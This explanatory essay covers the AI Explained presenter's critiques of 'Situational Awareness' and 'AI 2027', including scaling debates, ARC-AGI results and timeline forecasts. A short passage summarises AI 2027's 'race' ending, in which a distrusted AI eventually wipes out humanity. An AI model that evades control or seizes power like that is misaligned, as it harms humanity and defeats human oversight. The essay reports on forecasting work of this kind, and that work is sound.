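# AI Explained on Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and other AGI forecasts

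## The channel and the two forecasts

AI Explained is a YouTube channel and podcast about artificial intelligence, run by a British presenter who goes by Philip. He covers new models, research papers and forecasts of where the technology is heading. Two of those forecasts are unusually detailed and widely read. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, also a former OpenAI employee, published the scenario "AI 2027" with four co-authors in April 2025. Both describe AI that does the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and surpasses human ability soon afterwards. Philip takes both forecasts seriously but disputes important steps in each.

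AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Forecasters define these terms differently, so a predicted date means little without the forecaster's definition.

### Philip's work

On the AI Explained podcast page, Philip describes his subject as "the arrival of smarter-than-human AI" and promises to be "hype-free". So he accepts that such AI is coming, but disagrees with the forecasters about how and how quickly it will arrive.

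His episodes in early 2026 ran between 14 and 28 minutes, and most covered a new model and the documents released with it. He makes a point of reading those documents himself. When Anthropic published a 244-page report on its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, he read it all, "old-school, no AI summary", and drew more than thirty highlights from it. Two months earlier he had worked through about 250 pages on two rival models released within 26 minutes of each other. The episode notes link to the papers, posts and interviews he used. He also writes a newsletter, Signal to Noise. The title of its 4 April 2025 issue, published the day after "AI 2027" appeared, included "Former OpenAI Researcher Predicts 2027 ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He runs AI Insiders for paying members, which Big Think describes as a community of more than 1,000 professionals working in generative AI.

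Philip also created SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning on which people long outscored models. He presents it as evidence of a remaining gap between human reasoning and that of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Having built the test may incline him to think it measures something important, but he has also publicised the gap's narrowing. In February 2026 he reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had set a new SimpleBench record, in an episode about whether benchmarks were still a good guide to machine intelligence. He also returns to ARC-AGI, François Chollet's set of grid puzzles whose rules a solver must work out from a few examples.

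Philip's comments on the two forecasts are mostly spoken, and the written versions are automatic transcripts that garble names. METR, an organisation that measures how much AI models can do on their own, appears as "Meta", which is also a company that builds models, so only the context shows which one he meant. He also made a 45-minute breakdown of "Situational Awareness" for paying members on Patreon. Non-members can judge his case against Aschenbrenner only from the free videos, which may leave out points he made to members.

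### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people. By the time he published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* (2024), he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he had a financial as well as a reputational stake in the subject. His central claim is that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", a conclusion he reaches by what he calls counting the OOMs, or orders of magnitude.

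An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a tenfold increase. He counts OOMs of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power adds one OOM, just as using ten times the computing power would.

He estimates that training compute grows by about 0.5 OOMs a year, a trend that had held for about 15 years. He also uses about 0.5 OOMs a year for algorithmic progress. The best data on algorithms come from image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and estimates for language models agree but have wider error bars. Half an OOM is a factor of a little over three, so the two together multiply effective compute by ten each year. After four years, that gives 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

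Aschenbrenner's own best guess is ten times higher, about 100,000. His component estimates, in OOMs, show where the difference comes from:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2 "very likely", 3 "plausible" |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess 5 |

The extra factor of ten matters because Aschenbrenner says the coming four years should bring another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and four OOMs would fall short of even the low estimate for that earlier jump. If algorithms contribute two OOMs, his best guess, compute has to contribute three to reach five. That requires a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he thought plausible but less certain than one costing tens of billions.

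Aschenbrenner then translates the number into a level of ability. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, able to string a few plausible sentences together, and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He reasons that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would probably produce models that outperform people with PhDs. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this. One can estimate effective compute, but "preschooler" and "high-schooler" are loose descriptions of what impressed people at the time, and Aschenbrenner admits that the comparison is flawed. Philip's doubts about scaling begin at this step.

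The remaining ingredient is unhobbling, Aschenbrenner's word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it reason step by step before answering. He cites METR's results on a set of tasks that require a model to act as an agent. The base GPT-4 model scored 5%, and the version OpenAI released after further training scored 20%. Better training, tools and supporting software later raised the score to nearly 40%. He finds such gains hard to convert into OOMs and leaves them out of the sum, though he thinks they matter about as much as the other two ingredients. He expected them to turn the chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, reads its files and spends weeks completing a project on its own.

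His definition of AGI is fairly demanding, requiring a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He expected it to automate basically all work that people can do remotely, but allowed that robotics might take longer and that regulation might slow adoption in medicine or law.

Aschenbrenner is more careful than his reputation suggests. He warned that the error bars were large and gave most space to the "data wall", the risk of running out of text to train on. Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), and one cleaned-up copy of the public web came to only about 30 trillion. Training on the same text repeatedly has diminishing returns. He saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall for lack of data, but guessed that the companies would solve the problem with synthetic data and models that learn by practising.

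In the second essay he describes how AGI could lead to superintelligence through a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up further. He estimates that the chips of 2027 could generate about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals some 200 million people thinking around the clock, or 100 million if half the chips are used for experiments. He argues that a workforce this large could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year, adding five or more OOMs. He considers several bottlenecks, including the computing power needed for experiments, and judges that none would definitively stop the process. The remaining essays cover trillion-dollar computing clusters, the theft of AI secrets by China, the control of superintelligent systems, and a US government AGI project that he expected by 2027 or 2028.

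### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025) presents its forecast as a story rather than an extrapolation like Aschenbrenner's. Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material to make it readable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario covers 2025 and 2026 in stretches of several months and then goes month by month through 2027. It centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company that concentrates on building AI to speed up its own research.

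AI 2027 tracks that speed-up with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier excludes growth in computing power. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 with a model named Agent-1, and Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3 in January 2027. In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so China has the model too.

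Agent-3, a superhuman coder, arrives in March 2027. AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AGI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at thirty times human speed. Yet the multiplier rises only to four, because writing code is just one part of research. Researchers must also choose which experiments to run, and experiments take time however quickly someone codes them.

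From there, OpenBrain uses its automated coders to train the skills its models still lack, and by the end of 2027 it has superintelligence. Philip particularly questions this part of the scenario. AI 2027 itself says this progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than the scenario shows.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on with an AI it has reason to distrust, and the AIs eventually wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pulls back and rebuilds its systems so that people can follow the AIs' reasoning, and humans keep control. The slowdown ending was written later, to provide a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. AI 2027 does not recommend either ending.

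AI 2027 relied heavily on METR's time horizon to date the arrival of the superhuman coder. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon for coding tasks had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. AI 2027 projected that if the trend kept speeding up, models by March 2027 could do tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability rather than METR's usual 50%.

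Doubling every four months for two years multiplies the horizon by 64, which turns one hour into eight working days. Going from hours to years by March 2027 therefore requires each doubling to come sooner than the last.

### What the authors of the scenario expected, and expect now

In a note added to "AI 2027" in November 2025, its five writers explained that 2027 had been their modal year for the arrival of AGI, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. It can be later than the modal year when the possible dates have a long tail, because 2027 can be more likely than any other single year while most of the probability still falls after it. Lifland told AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began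 writing. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has since revised its dates repeatedly and changed its milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of an Automated Coder as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived when a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the group equates with AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

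| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 in the scenario; Lifland's median 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028, previously late 2029; Lifland's mid-2030, previously early 2032 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All six signatories: likely in 2027 |
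| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

In July 2025 the team delayed its median date for the superhuman coder by a year and a half. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The team then moved its dates earlier, and by August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. The team had also stopped relying on the time horizon alone, since nobody could say what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. It now preferred to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

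The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, mainly because of a report from METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Their new dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. They also depend heavily on the speed-up estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and a figure near 1.3 would remove much of the case for earlier dates.

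## Does scaling lead straight to AGI?

In June 2024, the month Aschenbrenner published his essays, Philip released the video *AI Won't Be AGI, Until It Can At Least Do This*. It opens with one of Chollet's ARC-AGI grid puzzles, in which small squares fill in with darker blue. GPT-4 couldn't find the rule. Philip took this as evidence that language models were not generally intelligent and argued that making them bigger would not fix the problem.

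### Recalling procedures and creating them

His explanation is that a language model can recall reasoning procedures, which he calls programs, from its training data but cannot create new ones. A model can do well on a maths test because programs in its training data can answer many of the questions, but it fails on ARC-AGI because Chollet designed the puzzles to require new ones. According to Philip, models still failed on a new puzzle after people had trained them on millions of similar ones. He saw a similar gap in factual recall. A model could name the mother of the actor Gabriel Macht but, given her name, could not name her son.

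Philip played a clip in which Chollet argued that models can't be trained on every procedure they would need, because life keeps producing situations that nobody has seen. Chollet compared life to a strategy game with a partly hidden map, where a player can't memorise every route and has to adapt. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model handled a task that was new to it.

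The argument is weakest where it extends from GPT-4 to larger models, because GPT-4's failure on a puzzle is poor evidence about a model with a thousand times the computing power. Philip drew on a study which found that image models, whatever their size or design, needed far more examples than a child does to learn a word such as "camel". But the study also found that more capable models were closing the gap on things that rarely appear in pictures. Philip reported both findings and concluded that more data helps "but it definitely won't be enough". The study is better evidence that more data helps than that it won't be enough.

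Philip then summarized Aschenbrenner as expecting a "straight march to AGI" from giving today's language models more data and more parameters (weights). Philip called this "far too simplistic".

### Six routes to better models

The second half of the video is more hopeful. Philip goes through six lines of research that might bring language models closer to general intelligence. Most of them are ways to find or supply the missing programs.

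One is to train a model to combine concepts it has already learned. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried this in a 2023 paper in *Nature*, using a made-up language in which one word might mean "green" and another "double". Their model worked out the rules from examples and applied them to phrases it had not seen. It had 1.4 million parameters, while GPT-4, which did badly at the same challenge, reportedly had 1.8 trillion. But the small model failed on a new kind of task, so Philip considered it only a very small step towards AGI.

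Researchers can also check a model's reasoning step by step. Google DeepMind trained a second model to recognise faulty steps, using chains of reasoning that had led to right and wrong answers. When this checker chose among many attempted solutions, the score on a maths benchmark rose from about 50% to about 70%. It then levelled off, even with more than a hundred solutions to choose from. Philip suggested this may be because no amount of supervision can supply a necessary program that is absent from the training data. Simulators can check a model's ideas too. Jason Ma, who used a language model and a simulator to develop training methods for robots, told Philip that the model's tendency to make things up was useful there, because it produced a hundred different ideas and the simulator picked out the good ones.

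The best ARC-AGI score at the time, 34%, came from training the model during the test. Jack Cole and colleagues took the few worked examples in each puzzle, generated many more in the same style, and fine-tuned the model on them before it answered. Their model had only 240 million parameters. Chollet said the score would be 1% or 2% without this fine-tuning.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a prominent sceptic of language models, paired GPT-4 with conventional rule-based software to plan how to unstack and restack blocks into a required arrangement. GPT-4 proposed a plan, the software checked it and reported the errors, and GPT-4 tried again. Together they solved 82% of the puzzles. The method did poorly when Kambhampati's team replaced the names of household objects with mysterious words. GPT-4 alone had solved one puzzle in 600 on that version.

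The last two routes add knowledge during training. In one, researchers teach a separate network to carry out algorithms such as sorting, then train a language model with access to what that network has learned. In the other, experts write down unpublished know-how. The mathematician Terence Tao had observed that journals publish successful proofs but not the failed attempts and repairs, which would be more valuable training data. Philip expected notable progress from recording such knowledge, but no sudden explosion, because human experts have to explain their reasoning.

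Overall, he stood between the two camps of the time. He said that "nothing in the literature indicates that AGI is at all imminent," but he also rejected the view that AI was all hype.

### How much the two men disagree

Philip's public summary is unfair to Aschenbrenner because it mentions parameters and data but leaves out algorithms and unhobbling, two of the three ingredients in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

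Several of Philip's six routes would count as unhobbling. Planning software is a tool, and checking a hundred chains of reasoning gets more out of an existing model. Aschenbrenner had also described large untapped gains from letting a model work on a problem for the equivalent of months rather than minutes. Even the idea of recording experts' failed attempts resembles how he hoped to get past the data wall.

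The remaining disagreement is about how predictable the missing pieces are. Aschenbrenner treats new algorithms as a trend that will probably continue, while Philip considers reasoning about unfamiliar problems an open research question with no timetable. Later in June 2024, in *How Far Can We Scale AI?*, Philip said that progress on reasoning would depend on "new research breakthroughs not just more scale".

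His main example in that video was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had apparently trained it with about four times the compute of its predecessor, and it was better across the board, but Philip found it hard to call the model four times better. He asked it to find three questions in a document of several hundred pages and turn them into flashcards. Two were perfect. In the third, the model miscopied the question and changed the answer options, so a user would still have to check everything. This is a fair complaint about reliability, but weak evidence against Aschenbrenner, since four times the compute is only 0.6 orders of magnitude.

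Noam Brown of OpenAI gave better evidence when he said researchers had hoped that training on several kinds of data, such as images as well as text, would help models with the basic reasoning needed for noughts and crosses, but that it hadn't. Philip called this "somewhat devastating to the naive scaling hypothesis". But in September, in *$125B for Superintelligence?*, he described himself as "somewhat agnostic" about how far scaling would go and said he wanted to see how the next models performed.

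### Diminishing returns, then o3

The first news about those models was discouraging. In November 2024 The Information reported a leak that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had matched GPT-4 after a fifth of its training, but that the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Philip's video on the report, *Leak*, shows that selective quotation could easily make the same week's news sound like a story of collapse or of imminent triumph.

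Philip thought the answer might lie in data efficiency, or how well a model picks out the few relevant pieces of reasoning from the trillions of words it trained on. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, suggested a way to do this. A model that produces 10,000 answers is more likely to include a correct one, and even a slightly better underlying model is much more likely to recognise it. Philip proposed watching FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that take specialist mathematicians hours or days. At the time, models solved 1–2% of them. He said viewers should expect rapid progress if the o1 approach worked.

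OpenAI announced o3 six weeks later, and it solved more than 25%. It also scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, where GPT-4 had scored almost nothing. Philip responded the same night with *o3 - wow*, saying OpenAI had supplied evidence that the supposed wall "did not in fact exist". He admitted he had not predicted such a large leap so soon, and told nearly everyone listening to adjust their timelines.

As Philip understood the method, OpenAI has a model generate many chains of reasoning, keeps those that reach a verifiably correct answer, and trains the model on them. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. It works on any task whose answers a computer can check, so Philip wrote in the episode notes that "almost any benchmark could fall, and at short notice". He expected slower progress on tasks where quality is a matter of taste, such as personal writing.

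The o3 result also changed Philip's account of what models lack. He still said that o3 and its successors would beat a challenge only if the reasoning steps appeared in their training data, but Chollet had designed the ARC-AGI puzzles not to appear there. Philip responded by treating reasoning as a spectrum, on which models had always reasoned a little, only less efficiently than people. In June he had made the stronger claim that models could not do fresh reasoning at all. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, went further than Philip in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), describing o3 as able to adapt to tasks it had never encountered.

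Philip calculated that o3's high ARC-AGI score had cost about $350,000 in computing, and the model still failed some puzzles that people find easy. He did not expect cost to hold models back for long, and he thought they could also beat his own benchmark, SimpleBench. One SimpleBench question describes a glove that falls off a bike and gives the speed of a river, and o1 failed to account for the glove landing on the road. Philip attributed this to a shortage of spatial training data, which physics simulators could supply.

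An OpenAI researcher said o3 came from scaling up the reinforcement learning that had produced o1, with no special new technique. So scaling had worked, but the scaling was in a stage of training that barely featured in the June argument.

### GPT-4.5 and the demand for compute

Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model without the extended reasoning. In *GPT 4.5 - not so much wow*, Philip called it a glimpse of how language models would have turned out if companies had done nothing but make them bigger. GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, the company's standard model.

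| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching code changes by OpenAI's engineers | 6% | 7% | 42% (deep research, built on o3) |
| SimpleBench | about 18% | about 35% (first run) | about 48% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early result) |

Philip recalled that in 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected larger models alone to begin automating large parts of the economy. They had not, but Philip said reasoning had given the companies a "get out of jail free card", a new way to turn money and compute into progress.

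GPT-4.5 counts against Amodei's claim more than against Aschenbrenner's. Philip described it as a test of what a network ten times bigger, or one order of magnitude, could do. Aschenbrenner expected a leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 only after about five orders of magnitude more effective compute. Philip also pointed out that a modestly better base model could become a much better reasoning model. But he cited a warning from Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, that reasoning, too, would eventually need ten times the investment for each further step.

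In April 2025 Philip made a different argument, about who would get the compute. *o3 breaks (some) records, but AI becomes pay-to-win* starts from a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that by 2030 companies could train a model with 100,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, an increase of five orders of magnitude (OOMs). Philip then listed other demands on computing power. Models might be 10 or 100 times bigger, users might grow from 600 million to six billion, and each might use AI ten times as much. Longer reasoning, faster replies and video would add more. He could imagine companies using 12 OOMs in all, so five "wouldn't be nearly enough". He doubted that Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive in 2026 or 2027, though he allowed for a "proto-AGI" within a few years at a very high price.

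This is a good reason to expect expensive subscriptions, but a weaker reason to expect AGI later. Companies could use the 12 OOMs if they served everyone generously, but they don't have to do that before training or running an AGI. In Aschenbrenner's story, the company first uses AGI internally for AI research, and paying customers compete for the same model only if managers decide they should. Philip's point holds to the extent that managers decide this, and he thought Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already giving more weight to products.

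Philip returned to the question in December 2025, after Amodei said that Anthropic knew how to scale to AGI. The description of AI Explained's *You Are Being Told Contradictory Things About AI* lists chapters on scaling to AGI and on whether AI must first learn to improve itself. It gives no verdict, but promises competing narratives and the facts behind them "for you to decide". In his notes for another episode a month earlier, Philip had pointed to research on continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, which he said people had considered a long-term obstacle.

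### Later ARC-AGI results

Chollet's second set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, remained difficult for AI longer than the first. In December 2025 the best commercial model scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, and the best system built to refine a model's answers scored 54%. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small game-like environments whose rules a player has to discover by acting. People could solve all of them, while the leading models of early 2026 scored 0.5% or less, as R&D World reported.

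In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. With different software around it, the same model reached 99.9%, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra turned unfamiliar environments into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. That comes very close to creating a new program for a new problem, which Philip said in June 2024 language models could not do.

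The two scores also illustrate unhobbling. In the standard test, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize explains that the other set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Many reports compared the 99.9% with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) pointed out that the 7.8% came from the standard test. The fair comparison is between the two standard-test scores, which rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large increase.

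Axios reported at the launch that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. ARC Prize declined to say so. Its environments are bounded and follow fixed rules, unlike most work. Philip had anticipated this dispute in his o3 video. By Chollet's standard, AGI arrives when nobody can devise a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. Philip objected that a single surviving test could then outweigh all the others. He thought it might be fairer to ask whether tests that favour people had become harder to write than tests that favour AI.

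The earlier contrast between o3 and GPT-4.5 is better evidence than ARC-AGI scores, which can't show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. Philip noted in his GPT-4.5 video that OpenAI had built o3 on GPT-4o, yet deep research, which runs on o3, beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on almost every benchmark.

That result supports both Philip's doubt that adding parameters and data would be enough and Aschenbrenner's decision to count better methods alongside compute. Compute still mattered, because reinforcement learning on that scale and the long reasoning it produces use a lot of it.

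## Would automated coding bring superintelligence within a year?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027, uses the automated coders to speed up its research, and has superintelligence by December. Philip responded in *AI CEO*, a video he released on 7 April 2025, four days after the scenario appeared. He had spent several hours reading it and was "not particularly convinced".

### The argument behind the story

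Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, set out the reasoning that the story leaves mostly implicit. It has four premises:

1. By about March 2027, an AI company has a superhuman coder.
2. Automated coding makes the company's algorithmic progress about five times faster.
3. At that speed, the company soon builds an AI that also beats its best researchers at deciding which experiments to run.
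4. An AI that good at AI research soon produces AI that is much better than people at every other intellectual task.

The supplement assumes the first premise and estimates the rest. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how long human researchers would need without AI, then work out how much AI would shorten that time. They think people would probably need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. If research runs between 5 and 25 times faster along the way, that step would take about four months.

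| Milestone | Median date (80% range) | Speed of algorithmic progress | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 times | 95 years |
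| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 times | |

The estimates of how long humans alone would take add up to 118 years of research, which the forecast fits into 13 months without any growth in training compute. For the last step alone, the 80% range for human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

The speed-ups are guesses too. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the figure of five by listing the ways a superhuman coder could help and multiplying the gains together. The same method gave 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high. They chose 25 instead, which fitted two estimates drawn partly from surveys, one of five people and one of eight. They acknowledge that this casts some doubt on the five as well.

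### What Philip accepted

Philip admired the group for putting dates on its predictions. He said Kokotajlo had made some "amazing predictions" about AI in 2021, though on a fairly narrow range of questions. He also praised Kokotajlo for being willing to give up what Philip put at millions of dollars rather than sign OpenAI's non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the clause for everyone.

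He agreed that AI would help to improve AI, at least by checking and replicating research. OpenAI had just released a benchmark that tested models on replicating AI papers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21%. But he disagreed with the dates, and expected "a more epochal decade rather than couple of years".

### Can an AI do the whole coding job?

Philip doubted that a superhuman coder would arrive on schedule, partly because OpenAI can't train its models on the private code of Google, Meta or Amazon. That would matter for an AI meant to replace programmers everywhere, but the superhuman coder in AI 2027 only has to do the coding involved in AI research. Its developer can train it on the company's own code, and OpenAI's best engineers also work without access to Google's code.

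His point about messy work is harder to answer. He said benchmarks were becoming less reliable as a guide to real work, where a coder may have to deal with whole teams, get permissions and "pass all sorts of hurdles of common sense". He had been discussing such problems with the researchers who wrote METR's time-horizon paper, the main source for AI 2027's date. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede part of this, saying it is hard to train a model on tasks with no clear right answer, such as writing secure, clean code that does what the scientist in charge intended. But they assume that whoever builds a superhuman coder will already have solved this problem. That assumption is reasonable in a forecast that starts with a superhuman coder, but it gives no reason to expect one by 2027.

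Philip also said that not every benchmark was rising exponentially. His example was MLE-bench, which tests models on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best machine-learning system for a task. He chose it because a model that is good at machine-learning engineering can more easily improve itself. OpenAI's results, from GPT-4o to deep research, showed no surge.

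This counts against a view Kokotajlo held in 2024. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo thought almost every benchmark he had seen would reach its maximum score by the end of 2027 if its trend continued. But a few models released within a year of each other are weak evidence about the next two years. For example, FrontierMath scores were only 1–2% six weeks before o3 passed 25%.

Lifland's account of the forecast weakens the case for 2027 more than MLE-bench does. He told AXRP that the original model gave 45% weight to a steady exponential trend in time horizons and 45% to an accelerating one. In the accelerating version, each doubling took 90% as long as the last, a figure he chose because it seemed roughly reasonable. His argument for acceleration is that a model able to plan and correct its mistakes over a 100-year task already has most of the skills for a 500-year task, whereas going from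 one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills. This argument is plausible but doesn't establish a date. When the host suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and arrive at 2045, Lifland called this an unavoidable problem in current forecasting.

The original model was also wrong to treat a doubling of research speed by AI as a doubling of the rate at which software improves. Easy improvements run out, so the same speed-up achieves less later on. The replacement model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it projected smaller speed-ups before that point. The group has since moved its dates earlier again because of new evidence.

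### Who chooses the experiments?

Philip's strongest objection concerns the step from coding to research. Experiments use scarce computing power, and he asked whether a company would let a model choose which ones to run if it were "only 80% as good as your best researchers". He thought the company would defer to the researchers until the model consistently made better decisions.

Kokotajlo and Lifland largely agree about the early stage. In their main case, leading human scientists still choose the experiments, while AIs write the code, run it and watch the results, so they expect coding to become about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only five times faster. Faster coding would let a company concentrate its chips on the most promising project, which they think would speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments might contribute another factor of 1.2 to 2, and so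 might catching bugs and stopping failed runs early. They also allow for a small loss because copies of one model share the same blind spots.

The disagreement is about how soon AI will acquire research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already match the best researchers at this. They give a 55% chance that it will need better training environments to get there, and a 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem, which they think would take human researchers about five years to solve.

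Better research taste could also ease the compute shortage that worries Philip. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander argues that smarter researchers get more out of the same computing power. Lifland told AXRP that, in the newer model, unlimited coding labour might speed up research about 15-fold before the supply of experiments became the limit. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so he expects any very fast intelligence explosion to come mostly from taste.

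In that model, progress keeps accelerating if one number, M, is larger than another, beta. M is how many orders of magnitude more productive research becomes, through better taste, when software efficiency rises tenfold. Beta is how many orders of magnitude the accumulated total of research must grow to produce a tenfold rise in efficiency. With invented figures of 2 for M and 1 for beta, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes research 100 times more productive, but the next tenfold gain requires only ten times as much accumulated research, so it arrives sooner. If M were 0.5, research would become only about three times more productive, and each gain would take longer than the one before.

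Lifland estimates M from surveys of how much researchers differ in taste and from how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other fields. He estimates beta from the history of AI progress. Both numbers are very uncertain. Philip gives no estimate of either, so his argument explains why a company might delay handing over decisions but not how long the delay would last.

### Tests in the physical world

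Philip's remaining objection was that many improvements require physical tests. His example was the F-47, a fighter jet the Pentagon had just announced. An AI might improve the design in a simulation, but unless the simulation exactly matches the aircraft, someone has to test a real one to know whether the new design is better. He said the same problem arises in 10,000 other fields where data is private or simulations are imperfect.

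This doesn't affect AI 2027's research loop, because a company can test a new training algorithm in its own data centre. The scenario puts the physical changes later, in what Lifland described to AXRP as an "industrial explosion" in 2028 and 2029, in which robots build factories that make more robots. Astral Codex Ten similarly distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automating the economy, such as the time it takes to build a factory. AI 2027 mainly disputes the limits on AI progress.

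The objection does apply to the fourth premise, because a superintelligence would have to excel at aircraft design too, and an AI that excels at AI research would still have to learn that from data or tests. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at their 95 human-only years by comparing this step with the previous one, not by asking what each field would require. Their range is wide enough to include Philip's view. Lifland later told AXRP that his median was two years from full automation of coding to superintelligence, with about a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten.

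### Philip's later videos on self-improvement

Six weeks after the AI 2027 video, Philip discussed a working example of automated coding, the system introduced in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It uses Gemini models to design algorithms. A person supplies a problem, starting code and an automatic way to score the results. The models propose changes to the code, and the system scores each new version and keeps the best ones to build on.

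In *AI Improves at Self-improving*, Philip reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 50-year-old record. It had also recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. He accepted that the feedback loop was real, since a more efficient Gemini would lead to a better AlphaEvolve. He also thought the system was strong evidence against a permanent data wall, because the programs it discovers can help train the next model.

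But he said it was not quite "confirmation of an imminent fast takeoff", because it works only on problems whose answers a computer can score. That limit is more serious for drug discovery than for AI research, where a computer can often score a new training method by trying it. The bigger obstacle for AI research is the cost of all those trials. The size of the gains also matters, because a 1% saving is worth a lot of money to Google but adds very little speed to a feedback loop.

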